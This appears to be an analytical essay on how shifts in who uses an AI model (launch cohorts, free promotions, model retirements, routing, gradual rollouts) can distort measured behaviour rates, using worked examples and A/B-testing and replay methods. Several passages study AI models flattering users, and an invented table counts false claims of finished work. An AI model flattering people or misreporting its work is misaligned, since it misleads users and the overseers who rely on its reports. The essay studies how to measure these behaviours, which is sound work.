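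Many people who started using GPT-4o mini in its launch month, July 2024, kept using it, but few who started later did. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick lost users quickly from every cohort, including the first. Some DeepSeek users left and came back. In the April 2025 cohort of DeepSeek R1, retention rose again around month three. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited their work better, but a new project or a change in a rival's price could also have brought them back.

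To explain the loyal launch cohorts, the team suggests that some people have a task no existing model can do. They try each new release, and when one finally works, they build their software around it and stop looking. Later arrivals have already solved their problem elsewhere or are only experimenting, so they soon move on. Aubakirova calls this a hypothesis, and the records can't confirm it because they don't show whether a model did anyone's task well.

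Other explanations are possible. People who try a model in its first month may be OpenRouter's most active customers, who use many models every month and would count as retained by most of them. Software that calls a model automatically also keeps its owner counted as "active" until someone edits the code. The presence of very active customers can't fully explain retention, because they presumably also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick at launch but didn't keep using them. Something about the model seems to matter too.

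An old version's user mix can change just because newcomers stop arriving. Suppose 1,000 people start using a model each month. Of the launch cohort, 40% stay, while only 10% of each later cohort stay after their first month. Five months after launch, the model has 400 users from the launch month, 400 from the next four months, and 1,000 newcomers, so the launch cohort makes up 22% of users. If a successor then attracts all the newcomers, the old model has 900 users a month later, and the launch cohort's share has doubled to 44% without any change in its members' behavior.

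### xAI's free promotion

A promotion can quickly change who uses a model. OpenRouter's data on traffic by subject begins in May 2025, and for most of the period it covers, programming dominated the use of xAI's Grok models, often accounting for more than 80% of their tokens. In late November their use became more varied, with more technology, roleplay and academic work. Around the same time, some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free, and Aubakirova and colleagues think this brought in many people who weren't developers.

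They infer this from the timing. Their figures also combine all of xAI's models, including the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, so part of the shift may reflect which model was free. The subject labels come from about 0.25% of prompts, sent by customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices.

The figures are shares of tokens, which exaggerate programming's share of requests because programming prompts on OpenRouter are three to four times as long as general ones. If they are four times as long, 80% of the tokens is only half of the requests. The study gives no exact share for programming after the promotion began, but if it had fallen to half of the tokens, it would have been only a fifth of the requests.

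The table shows what a before-and-after comparison could then have found, using invented rates for two behaviours and a model that doesn't change.

| | Programming requests | Other requests | All requests before (50% programming) | All requests after (20% programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of finished work | 3% | 0.5% | 1.75% | 1.0% |
| Flattery | 1% | 5% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

The model would seem to have become more honest and more flattering within a few weeks. If xAI had released a new version at the same time, people would probably have attributed both changes to it, and someone might have tried to explain why training a model to be honest makes it flatter people. When the promotion ended and the casual users left, both rates would have moved back, as if xAI had undone the change.

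Splitting the requests by subject would remove the error here, but perhaps not in real data, because people who get a model free in a consumer app probably ask easier programming questions than professional developers do.

Comparisons between providers have the same problem even without a promotion. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. Using this traffic to compare how much Claude and DeepSeek flatter people would largely mean comparing programmers with people who roleplay or chat casually.

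### The people who kept GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), so its records covered almost everyone who used ChatGPT without choosing a model. When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, some because the change disrupted how they worked and others because they felt they had lost a companion. Within days, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

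GPT-4o returned for paying users. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000 people. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers could use the model menu, so most of the other 99.9% may have been unable to choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so on a given day.

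OpenAI said it restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and preferred its warmth and conversational style. Posts from the protest campaign suggest similar motives. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 #keep4o posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work. These posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who campaign for a model may differ from those who quietly keep using it. Wu examined 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and also found that many people valued the relationship they had built with the model.

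People who had used GPT-4o to fix spreadsheet formulas had much less reason to go back to it. To see how that affects a comparison, suppose an old version has 100,000 conversations a day, 10,000 of them with people who treat it as a companion. It flatters the user in 10% of those conversations and 2% of the rest. Then a new version comes out that behaves identically. A fifth of the companion conversations and nine-tenths of the others move to it.

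| | Companion conversations | Other conversations | Conversations with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version before the release | 10,000 | 90,000 | 2.8% |
| Old version after the release | 8,000 | 9,000 | 5.8% |
| New version after the release | 2,000 | 81,000 | 2.2% |

The old version's rate more than doubles, although its weights, the numbers set by training, haven't changed. Comparing the two versions during the same week rules out the effects of holidays and other changes over time, but here it makes the error larger, because the release has split the users into two different groups. The before-and-after comparison shows a fall from 2.8% to 2.2%, while the same-week comparison shows 5.8% for the old version and 2.2% for the new one.

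For GPT-4o, some of any such gap would probably reflect the model's own behavior. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because the update was too flattering. But by late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. GPT-4o's record is therefore missing the later parts of some of the conversations most typical of its remaining users, which may have lowered its measured rate. Outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

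The retirement changed GPT-4o's mix of users again. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. For seven weeks, GPT-4o's text conversations in ChatGPT came from organisations' custom GPTs and no longer from the individual subscribers who had fought to keep it. Its weekly flattery rate could therefore have dropped sharply in February without any change to the model.

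Researchers outside OpenAI can't settle the matter by sending the same requests to the version those subscribers used. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates, on 17 February 2026. The most recent fixed copy it left available dates from November 2024, and the oldest, from May 2024, was due to be removed on 23 October 2026 (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)).

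### What happens when a company retires a version

Businesses often have practical reasons to keep an old version. They have tested it, adjusted their instructions to it and worked out what it costs. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests this is one reason old and new versions remain in use side by side, but warns that a snapshot of usage can't prove that customers are reluctant to move. Customers have to move when the provider retires the old version.

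ChatGPT users don't have to do anything when OpenAI retires a model. OpenAI has moved existing conversations and custom GPTs from retired models to their closest newer equivalents. Enterprise and Edu workspaces get the newest models automatically, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says they can turn on some older ones for a limited time if their work depends on them. The remaining records of old versions in those workspaces therefore come from organisations that found it difficult to switch.

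API requests for a retired model return an error, so someone has to edit the software that makes them. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for edits that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. He estimates that developers made 82% of these edits after the shutdown date. Half of the edits came more than 39 days after it.

Users seem much more likely to move late when they get less notice. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the moves came late, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. However, the Assistants API was an interface for building assistants rather than a model, and replacing it takes more planning. Human reviewers classed only 40% of the late edits they checked as repairs to software in use, and some of the rest just tidied up old code, so a late edit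 doesn't always mean that something had been broken for weeks.

Few developers switched providers when they changed models. Among the edits that named a new model, 8% switched to another company and another 16% added a second provider. Roughly 70% stayed with the same company, usually moving to the successor it recommended. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch than the others.

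Retirement therefore sends the successor users who had so far chosen not to use it, and can do so quickly. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, developers made 25 times as many of these edits as in a typical earlier week. Most of these developers probably kept prompts written for the old model, since only 8% of the edits in Kim's wider sample changed a prompt. If those prompts work less well with the successor, its failure rate will rise in the weeks after the retirement, even if the model itself has not changed.

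When a shutdown forces a program to switch versions, the program sends much the same requests to the old version one month and to its successor the next. A provider could therefore compare the two months for each customer, without having to ask how people who chose to switch differed from those who stayed. The comparison would still miss programs that nobody repaired after the shutdown, and seasonal changes could affect it.

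Kim's data has a similar gap, because he could find only edits to public code, and only those whose descriptions named the retired model. Large companies may behave differently. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month and has needed a new model about once a year. Its developers test candidate models and rewrite their instructions before they switch. When a customer like this switches, one team's decision moves millions of conversations to another model, and a before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of the new model and the new instructions.

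### Switching providers and using several at once

A provider's share of traffic can fall without its customers leaving. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes customers' willingness to pay more partly to the cost of switching. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic.

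The two figures cover slightly different sets of models, but the fall is far too large to be explained by that difference. Use of the four companies' models was still growing in absolute terms. If they had supplied nearly all of the closed models' 80%, total traffic must have more than tripled, with most of the growth going to other models. The new traffic could have come from new customers, or from existing customers who used cheaper models for their extra work. An analyst can't tell from a fall in market share whether the people using Claude or GPT models had changed.

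Some companies use several providers at once and have software choose a model for each request. This still seems to be rare in public code. Kim found that only 3% of the programs that moved off a retired model already had a gateway, a list of interchangeable models, or another layer that makes switching easier. Another 4% added one during the move. As with automatic routing inside ChatGPT, the routing rule determines which requests end up in each model's record.

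Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a day to one model. Of these, 800 are easy and fail 2% of the time, and 200 are hard and fail 15% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 4.6%. To save money, the company starts sending 600 of the easy requests to a cheaper model from another provider. The first model now gets 200 easy requests and 200 hard ones, and its failure rate rises to 8.5%.

A company that starts sending its easy requests to another provider still counts as a retained customer in the first provider's figures. Comparing the model's results for that company over time would not reveal why they changed, because the mix of requests has changed too. The analyst would need to separate the easy requests from the hard ones, and the first provider may not know that the easy ones are going elsewhere.

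## Can changing users produce a trend in an agent's behaviour?

New users arrive and existing users change their habits gradually. Over several months, both can shift a measured rate, making it look as if the models are steadily changing. Anthropic faced this problem in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, its February 2026 study of how long Claude Code works without human involvement.

### Longer turns in Claude Code

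Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable. The trend therefore concerns very few turns. A typical session has about four prompts, so a turn this long occurs roughly once every 250 sessions.

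The rise in turn length continued smoothly as new models came out. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, turn length would have jumped at each launch. It suggests that heavy users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious jobs, and that the product was improving. It concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

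As further support, Anthropic cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time Claude runs, so the gap between them is weak evidence of unused ability. Anthropic also warns that the two are not directly comparable.

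Turn length is also a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Shortly before the study came out, Anthropic released a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes without changing the work done or adding supervision.

### Experience and supervision

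Anthropic found two large differences between newer and more experienced users.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions completed) | Over 40% (750 sessions completed) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions completed) | About 9% |

Someone who approves every action in advance can leave Claude alone with a long job, so automatic approval probably lengthens the longest turns. Interruptions end turns early. Experienced users plausibly have longer turns, but Anthropic's article doesn't show this because it doesn't break turn length down by experience.

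The differences may not come from experience alone. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had completed 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen to delegate from the start, just as heavy users of Copilot differed from light ones in their first conversations. New users also needed time to reach high session counts, so the highest counts come from later months, when newer models were available. Part of the apparent effect of experience may therefore be an effect of the models. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change the setting.

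Whatever the cause of these differences, a shift towards experienced users would raise the pooled rate of automatic approval. If the rate were 40% for experienced users and 20% for others, an increase in experienced users' share of sessions from 30% to 50% would raise the pooled rate from 26% to 30%.

The longest turns can respond much more strongly. Let $w$ be the share of turns that come from experienced users, and let $S_e(T)$ and $S_n(T)$ be the shares of experienced and newer users' turns that last longer than $T$ minutes. The 99.9th percentile is the value of $T$ for which

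$$w\,S_e(T) + (1-w)\,S_n(T) = 0.001$$

Suppose newer users' turns never last longer than 25 minutes, while 1% of experienced users' turns last longer than 25 minutes and 0.5% last longer than 45. If experienced users supply 10% of turns, then 0.1% of all turns (10% × 1%) last longer than 25 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If they supply 20%, then 0.1% of all turns (20% × 0.5%) last longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. This rise is about as large as the one in Claude Code, although neither group's turns have got longer.

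The median would hardly move. If 60% of experienced users' turns and 50% of newer users' turns last longer than 45 seconds, the share of all turns above that length rises only from 51% to 52%. A change of users can therefore produce the pattern Anthropic observed, in which the longest turns got longer while the median stayed steady.

This explanation works only if experienced users supplied a growing share of turns, and Claude Code was gaining users quickly. When a service grows by the same percentage every month and people leave at the same rates, its mix of long-standing and new users stays constant. If the number of users doubles every three months and nobody leaves, half of them have always joined within the past three months. Each user gains experience, but newcomers keep the average the same. The share of turns from experienced users could have risen only if growth slowed, fewer people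 left, or experienced users became more active. Anthropic doesn't publish the monthly figures that would show whether any of this happened in the autumn.

A young product is a partial exception. Its first users have used it since launch, so each month they have more experience with it than any user had before. A few of them could affect the longest turns without changing the median turn length.

### What a smooth rise rules out

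The smooth rise is evidence against the simple explanation that each new model immediately lengthened everyone's turns and nothing else mattered. However, the chart might hide small jumps, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day rolling average, which spreads a one-day jump over a week. A large jump would still be visible over three months.

A better model can also produce a smooth rise if people adopt it gradually. Suppose 0.1% of turns on the old version last longer than 25 minutes, compared with 0.3% on the new one, and the new version's share of turns grows from zero by 25 percentage points a week. The share of all turns that last this long then rises by 0.05 percentage points a week, from 0.10% to 0.30% over four weeks. The difference between the versions causes the whole increase, even though there is no jump on release day.

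People may also need a few weeks with a new model before they discover that it can handle longer jobs. The timing of the increase would then follow their growing trust, although that trust would be misplaced if the model had not improved. Because neither the users' trust nor the model's improvement would have produced the increase alone, it makes little sense to ask what share belongs to each.

Frequent product updates or harder tasks could also produce a smooth rise. Anthropic's study of expertise found that the work in Claude Code changed over those months, with fewer repairs and more writing and data analysis. Product changes sometimes coincide with new models. Anthropic extended auto mode to Max subscribers in the announcement that introduced Opus 4.7. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several plans, so automatic approval figures from before and after that change aren't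 directly comparable.

Anthropic's records of its own staff are better evidence that the models or the product improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. An influx of public users can't explain these changes. Greater experience doesn't obviously explain the fall in interventions, since experienced users outside the company interrupt more often per turn. But interruptions per turn and interventions per session are different measures, and the staff may have learned to write better instructions.

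Splitting the long turns by model version, user experience and week would separate many of these explanations.

| Explanation for the rise | What the split would show |
|---|---|
| A larger share of experienced users | No change among people at the same level of experience |
| The same people learning to trust Claude | Longer turns as individuals gain experience, even on one version |
| Gradual adoption of a better version | Longer turns on the new version than on the old one, and little change within either |
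| Product updates | Longer turns on every version after an update |
| More ambitious jobs | No change among jobs of similar size |

The last row also requires a measure of each job's size. The most informative comparison would be between the turns of equally experienced people who used different versions for similar jobs in the same weeks. If the new version's turns weren't longer than the old version's, gradual adoption of the new version couldn't explain the rise in turn length.

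### Shorter turns as the user base doubled

From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so by mid-February at least half of users had either been using the tool for no more than about six weeks or come back after a break.

In the invented example, suppose newcomers increase the total number of turns by a quarter, and none of their turns lasts longer than 25 minutes. Experienced users' share of turns falls from 20% to 16%, and the 99.9th percentile of turn length drops to between 25 and 45 minutes, even though no user has become less willing to let Claude work on its own.

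Anthropic suggests that the decline happened partly because its group of users grew and became more varied. It also suggests that people came back from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Both explanations fit the timing, and Anthropic thinks a combination of these and other factors is most likely. Its article doesn't show how much each contributed.

If newcomers can shorten the longest turns, they may also have done so during the autumn. In that case, the rise among people with a fixed amount of experience could have been steeper than the published rise. Overall, changing users could have made the published rise in those months either larger or smaller.

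Latent Space's newsletter article *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes the chart differently, reporting a dip as the user base doubled and then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. A rebound at a launch would be the kind of jump that Anthropic says is missing. However, a launch brings back keen users who want to try the new model on their hardest problems, so a jump would not prove that the model caused it.

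### Risky conversations among rated chats

A change in users may also have contributed to a trend in harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among the Claude.ai chats that users rated, though the rates stayed below 10%.

When the team divided the chats by subject, the rates within high-risk subjects rose too, so the overall rise was not an example of Simpson's paradox, at least for that division. These subjects tended to have higher rates in the months when they were more popular, possibly because the people who joined in those months relied on Claude more heavily than earlier users with the same kinds of problem. If so, the users within each subject changed, and dividing the chats by subject would not have removed the effect of that change.

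The share of rated conversations that are risky could rise just because better models give users fewer basic failures to complain about. In an invented example, 1,000 out of 100,000 conversations are risky. Users rate 2% of the risky conversations and 1% of the others, so 20 of the 1,010 rated conversations are risky, or 2.0%. If fewer complaints then halve the rating rate for the other conversations, 20 of 515 are risky, or 3.9%. The measured rate nearly doubles, although the share of all conversations that are risky is still 1%.

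Anthropic could test this by looking only at chats with a thumbs-up. If the trend came entirely from fewer complaints about failures, the share of these chats that were risky should have stayed about the same. Risky chats received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated chat, so there should be enough risky chats with a thumbs-up to check.

The team also measured signs of actual harm, such as a user adopting a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. These signs became more common in summer 2025 and less common again at the end of the period. The temporary rise could reflect a change in the models, in the users or in who left ratings.

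As with Claude Code, gradual adoption of a new model could explain why the overall trend built up over several months. Sharma and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which a release changes who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave. These changes are a source of error in an estimate of the new model's disposition, but they should be counted in an estimate of how much harm followed the release.

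### Training on one group's prompts and serving another

Neither of these studies could change the users while keeping everything else the same. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, came closer by training small models on prompts from different groups. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI models in return for their data. The prompts date from April 2023 to May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 opening prompts in English, along with the models' replies.

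The researchers treated each internet address as one user. They divided users into early, middle and late adopters by when they first appeared, and into low, medium and high volume by how many prompts they sent per day. Eight of the nine resulting groups had enough data, but low-volume late adopters sent too few prompts. To study change over time, the researchers put all the prompts in chronological order and split them into 12 periods with equal numbers of prompts. They also compared nine cities and regions, such as Paris, Tokyo and California.

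For each test, the pair trained a model on one group's prompts and replies, then had it answer a second group's prompts. They compared its answers with those of the same base model trained on the second group's prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The pair repeated the tests with three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Llama.

| What differed from the training data | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won | Average similarity of prompts |
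|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Different user group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Different region | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. On the similarity scale, where 1 means closely matching sets of prompts, pairs of random samples scored 0.96. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a "73% average loss", meaning that the models lost an average of 73% of comparisons, not that their accuracy fell by 73%.

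Prompts from different user groups had higher similarity scores than prompts from different periods, yet the models lost about twice as often in the tests between user groups. The test design partly explains this. The two models compared in a user-group test had no training group in common, while those compared in a test over time shared some training periods. For example, one might be trained on the first three periods and the other on the first six.

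The rival may also have had an unfair advantage. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that high-volume users often reused templates. They made sure that no test prompt was also in the rival's training data, but near-copies made from the same template could still have been there. Part of the 87% could therefore come from training on particular people's templates instead of from a general difference between groups. The result also comes from small models with fairly light training, so we can't use it to estimate how much worse GPT-6 or Claude would do with unfamiliar users.

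The experiment shows that the better of two models can depend on whose prompts they answer. One model was trained on early adopters' prompts and the other on late adopters' prompts, and each usually lost when it served the group it wasn't trained on. If two versions differed in this way, the group that sent more prompts would largely decide which version looked better overall. This would not be Simpson's paradox, because each version would win with its own group.

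### The search for a real reversal

None of the usage studies described so far documents a case of Simpson's paradox between two model versions in real use. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because finding one requires rates for each version within each group of users. These studies mostly report rates by version or by group, not both.

METR may have come closest to a suitable comparison. Anthropic (2026) gave METR and two university groups access to aggregate data on how people use Claude. METR's data covered about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic chose a period that spanned a model release so that METR could compare use before and after, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

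METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and compared that with the time it actually took. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save users considerably more time. METR checked the method on tasks with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and Claude's estimates correlated with those times. METR had not finished its write-up when Anthropic described the project in August 2026.

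Some of the extra time saved could come from the people who adopted the new model first. If they were more skilled, or gave it longer tasks, they might have saved more time with the old model too. The sample contains only people on consumer plans who let Anthropic use their data for training, which excludes business customers but doesn't correct for differences between early adopters and everyone else. Anthropic also says that the system doesn't support research that follows users over time, so METR couldn't compare the same people before and after they switched. Researchers could use the aggregate data Anthropic has published to check whether the newer model's advantage holds within each kind of task, if the published categories allow it.

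The figures for Claude Code give an idea of which differences a change in users could reverse. Suppose newcomers reduced experienced users' share of sessions from 50% to 40%. With a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups, the pooled rate of automatic approval would fall by 2 points. If a new version made people at every level of experience 1 point more likely to approve actions automatically, the pooled rate would still fall, and users would seem to trust the new version less. For interruptions, where the gap is 4 points, the same shift could reverse a difference of less than 0.4 points. A 10-point increase in automatic approval at every level of experience would be much harder to reverse, because more than half of all sessions would have to move from experienced users to newer ones.

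## Which tests keep the users the same?

A company can account for changing users before it collects any data. It can run an A/B test, randomly assigning people to the old or new version over the same period. It can also have both versions answer the same stored requests, which is usually called replay.

### How random assignment balances the groups

An A/B test of two model versions has five steps.

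1. The company decides who can take part, such as everyone on ChatGPT's Plus plan, and which behaviour it will count.
2. Software assigns each person at random to the old or the new version, and each person keeps that version throughout the test.
3. Both groups use the same product, with the same settings, over the same weeks.
4. A classifier grades a random sample of replies from each group.
5. The company compares the two rates and calculates how large a difference could have arisen by chance.

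Suppose 200,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, and 30% of them are going through a bad time that the logs don't record. Each group will contain about 30,000 of these people, and chance will rarely move that number by more than about 300. Programmers, newcomers and people with any other trait will also be split almost evenly, whether or not the company measured the trait. The shares hardly differ between the groups, so the mix effect is close to zero. Running both versions over the same weeks also matters, because a school holiday or an advertising campaign then affects both groups.

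Random assignment is less reliable at balancing the groups in small tests. With 100 people in each group, one could plausibly have 25 people who are having a bad time and the other 35. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a test of two algorithms for recommending ads, which was limited to people eligible for a few campaigns. Despite the random assignment, people who seldom responded to ads were more likely to be in the new algorithm's group. The two algorithms seemed to perform about equally overall, but when the analysts compared similar people, they estimated that the new one got 1.84% more responses per ad shown.

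### Flattery in GPT-5's early tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports early A/B tests that compared gpt-5-main, the fast model in GPT-5, with the latest version of GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies, flattery was 69% less common in gpt-5-main's replies to free users and 75% less common in its replies to paying users.

OpenAI calls these measurements preliminary, and it doesn't report how often either model flattered people, how many replies it graded, or the margin of error. A 75% fall could mean a drop from 8% of replies to 2%, or from just four flattering replies to one.

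The missing base rates also determine how a change of users would affect the pooled figures. If GPT-4o flattered free users in 2% of replies and paying users in 8%, for example, a larger share of replies to paying users would raise the pooled rate.

| | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | 2% | 0.62% |
| Paying users | 8% | 2.0% |
| All users, 10% of traffic from paying users | 2.6% | 0.76% |
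| All users, 50% of traffic from paying users | 5.0% | 1.31% |

If paying users supply 10% of traffic under both models, the pooled rate falls 71%, from 2.6% to about 0.76%. If they grow to half of the traffic after the switch, it falls only 50%, to 1.31%. The change of users would hide a substantial part of the improvement. But no mix of the two groups could reverse the result, because gpt-5-main's highest group rate is 2.0%, which is no higher than GPT-4o's lowest.

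With other base rates, a large enough shift towards paying users might make gpt-5-main look worse than GPT-4o. This would require paying users' rate under GPT-4o to be more than four times that of free users, so that gpt-5-main's rate among paying users was higher than GPT-4o's rate among free users. A large enough shift towards free users could have the same effect if their rate under GPT-4o was more than 3.2 times that of paying users. We can't rule out a reversal without the base rates. However, if the mix of users is the same for both models, the fall must be between 69% and 75% whatever the base rates are, which makes the two separate figures considerably more useful than a single pooled one.

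Even when people are randomly assigned to versions, the comparison can also be distorted because OpenAI sampled replies rather than people. Suppose 10% of replies under the old version go to people who want a companion, and 10% of those replies are flattering, compared with 2% of the rest. The pooled rate across all replies is 2.8%. The new version flatters each kind of user at the same rate as before, but people who want a companion like it less and send half as many messages. Its pooled rate is then 2.4%, even though the two groups contained the same mix of people. Averaging each person's rate would avoid this error, as long as nobody stopped using the model altogether.

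An A/B test also describes only the people who took part, and short tests include too many frequent users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would reach about 150 people, and two-thirds of them would be daily visitors, who are only half of the site's users. Doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias. The comparison between the two versions is still fair, but the result applies mainly to frequent users. If a new version helps them and confuses occasional users, a short test will overstate its overall benefit.

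### Reversals during a gradual rollout

Companies usually increase a new version's share of traffic gradually to 100%, as *SQR*, a paper from LinkedIn, describes (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018). They rarely give the version to half of their users on the first day. The gradual increase limits the damage if the new version has a serious fault, but it means that both the version's share and the users differ from day to day.

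Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warn in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that a gradual rollout can lead a company to choose the worse version because of Simpson's paradox. In a simplified example from this work at Microsoft, a website has a million visitors a day, and 1% of them get the new version on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The table shows how many visitors convert, meaning they do what the company wants, such as buying something.

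| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version does better on each day but worse overall. Saturday's visitors convert about half as often as Friday's, whichever version they see, and Saturday's visitors make up 98% of the new version's visitors but 34% of the old version's. Kitagawa's method, with the days as groups, gives a mix effect of −0.68 percentage points and a rate effect of +0.23, which add up to the difference of −0.46 points, apart from rounding.

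The experiment in this example gave the wrong answer even though every visitor got a version at random. Assignment was random within each day, but the chance of getting the new version rose from 1% to 50% between the days. A chatbot's traffic can vary in the same way, as the weekend rise in personal use of Claude.ai shows. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing the versions within each day and averaging the daily differences with fixed weights, or by ignoring the data from before the split became constant.

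The danger is greater when software adjusts the split automatically. Some marketing experiments use an algorithm that sends more traffic to whichever message has the better average so far. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes one that sent most traffic to message A after the eighth day, although message B had done better on most days. Message A's average gave some days more weight than others, and because message B now got little traffic, the experiment had little chance of correcting the mistake. A company that let such an algorithm divide its users between two model versions would run the same risk.

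Faults in the software can also unbalance the groups. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) describes a test in which the new version slowed down a website. Bots on the site took longer over each step, so the filter that normally removed them missed many of them. These bots made the new version's group about 3% larger than planned. Analysts look for such faults by checking whether the group sizes match the intended split. With 100,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely make the sizes differ by more than about 1%. A slow reasoning model could cause a similar problem if a chat service identifies bots by how quickly they send messages.

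### Giving both versions the same prompts

In a replay, the developer takes a sample of stored prompts, has both versions answer each one, and grades the answers. No user has to choose a version or be assigned to one. Any difference in the grades must come from the versions, from chance, or from how the developer ran the versions and graded their answers.

OpenAI used this method to compare how often its models made factual errors. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. A grading model, which could also browse, then checked each factual claim. OpenAI reports these results:

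| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of wrong claims was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and the share of responses with a major error was 44% lower. The second drop may be larger partly because gpt-5-main's responses contained fewer claims, about 6.5 on average compared with about 7.8 for GPT-4o, so each response had fewer chances to include a major error. The error rate per claim is the better guide to accuracy. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is much larger on both measures.

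The grader is a weak point because people who checked its decisions agreed with it about whether a claim was true only 75% of the time. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors that people had missed. Even so, the gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main is only 3.3 percentage points, and some of it could come from the grader marking one model's style slightly more harshly.

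OpenAI also measured flattery with a fixed set of messages, chosen because they resembled real traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. Flattery fell by similar amounts in the A/B tests (69% and 75%), although the fixed messages were harder than those users normally send. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is good evidence that gpt-5-main really did flatter people less.

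### Forecasting a release from old conversations

OpenAI has since used replay to forecast a new version's behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, along with the earlier messages in each conversation. The unreleased version wrote the next reply, and graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team applied the same graders to real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

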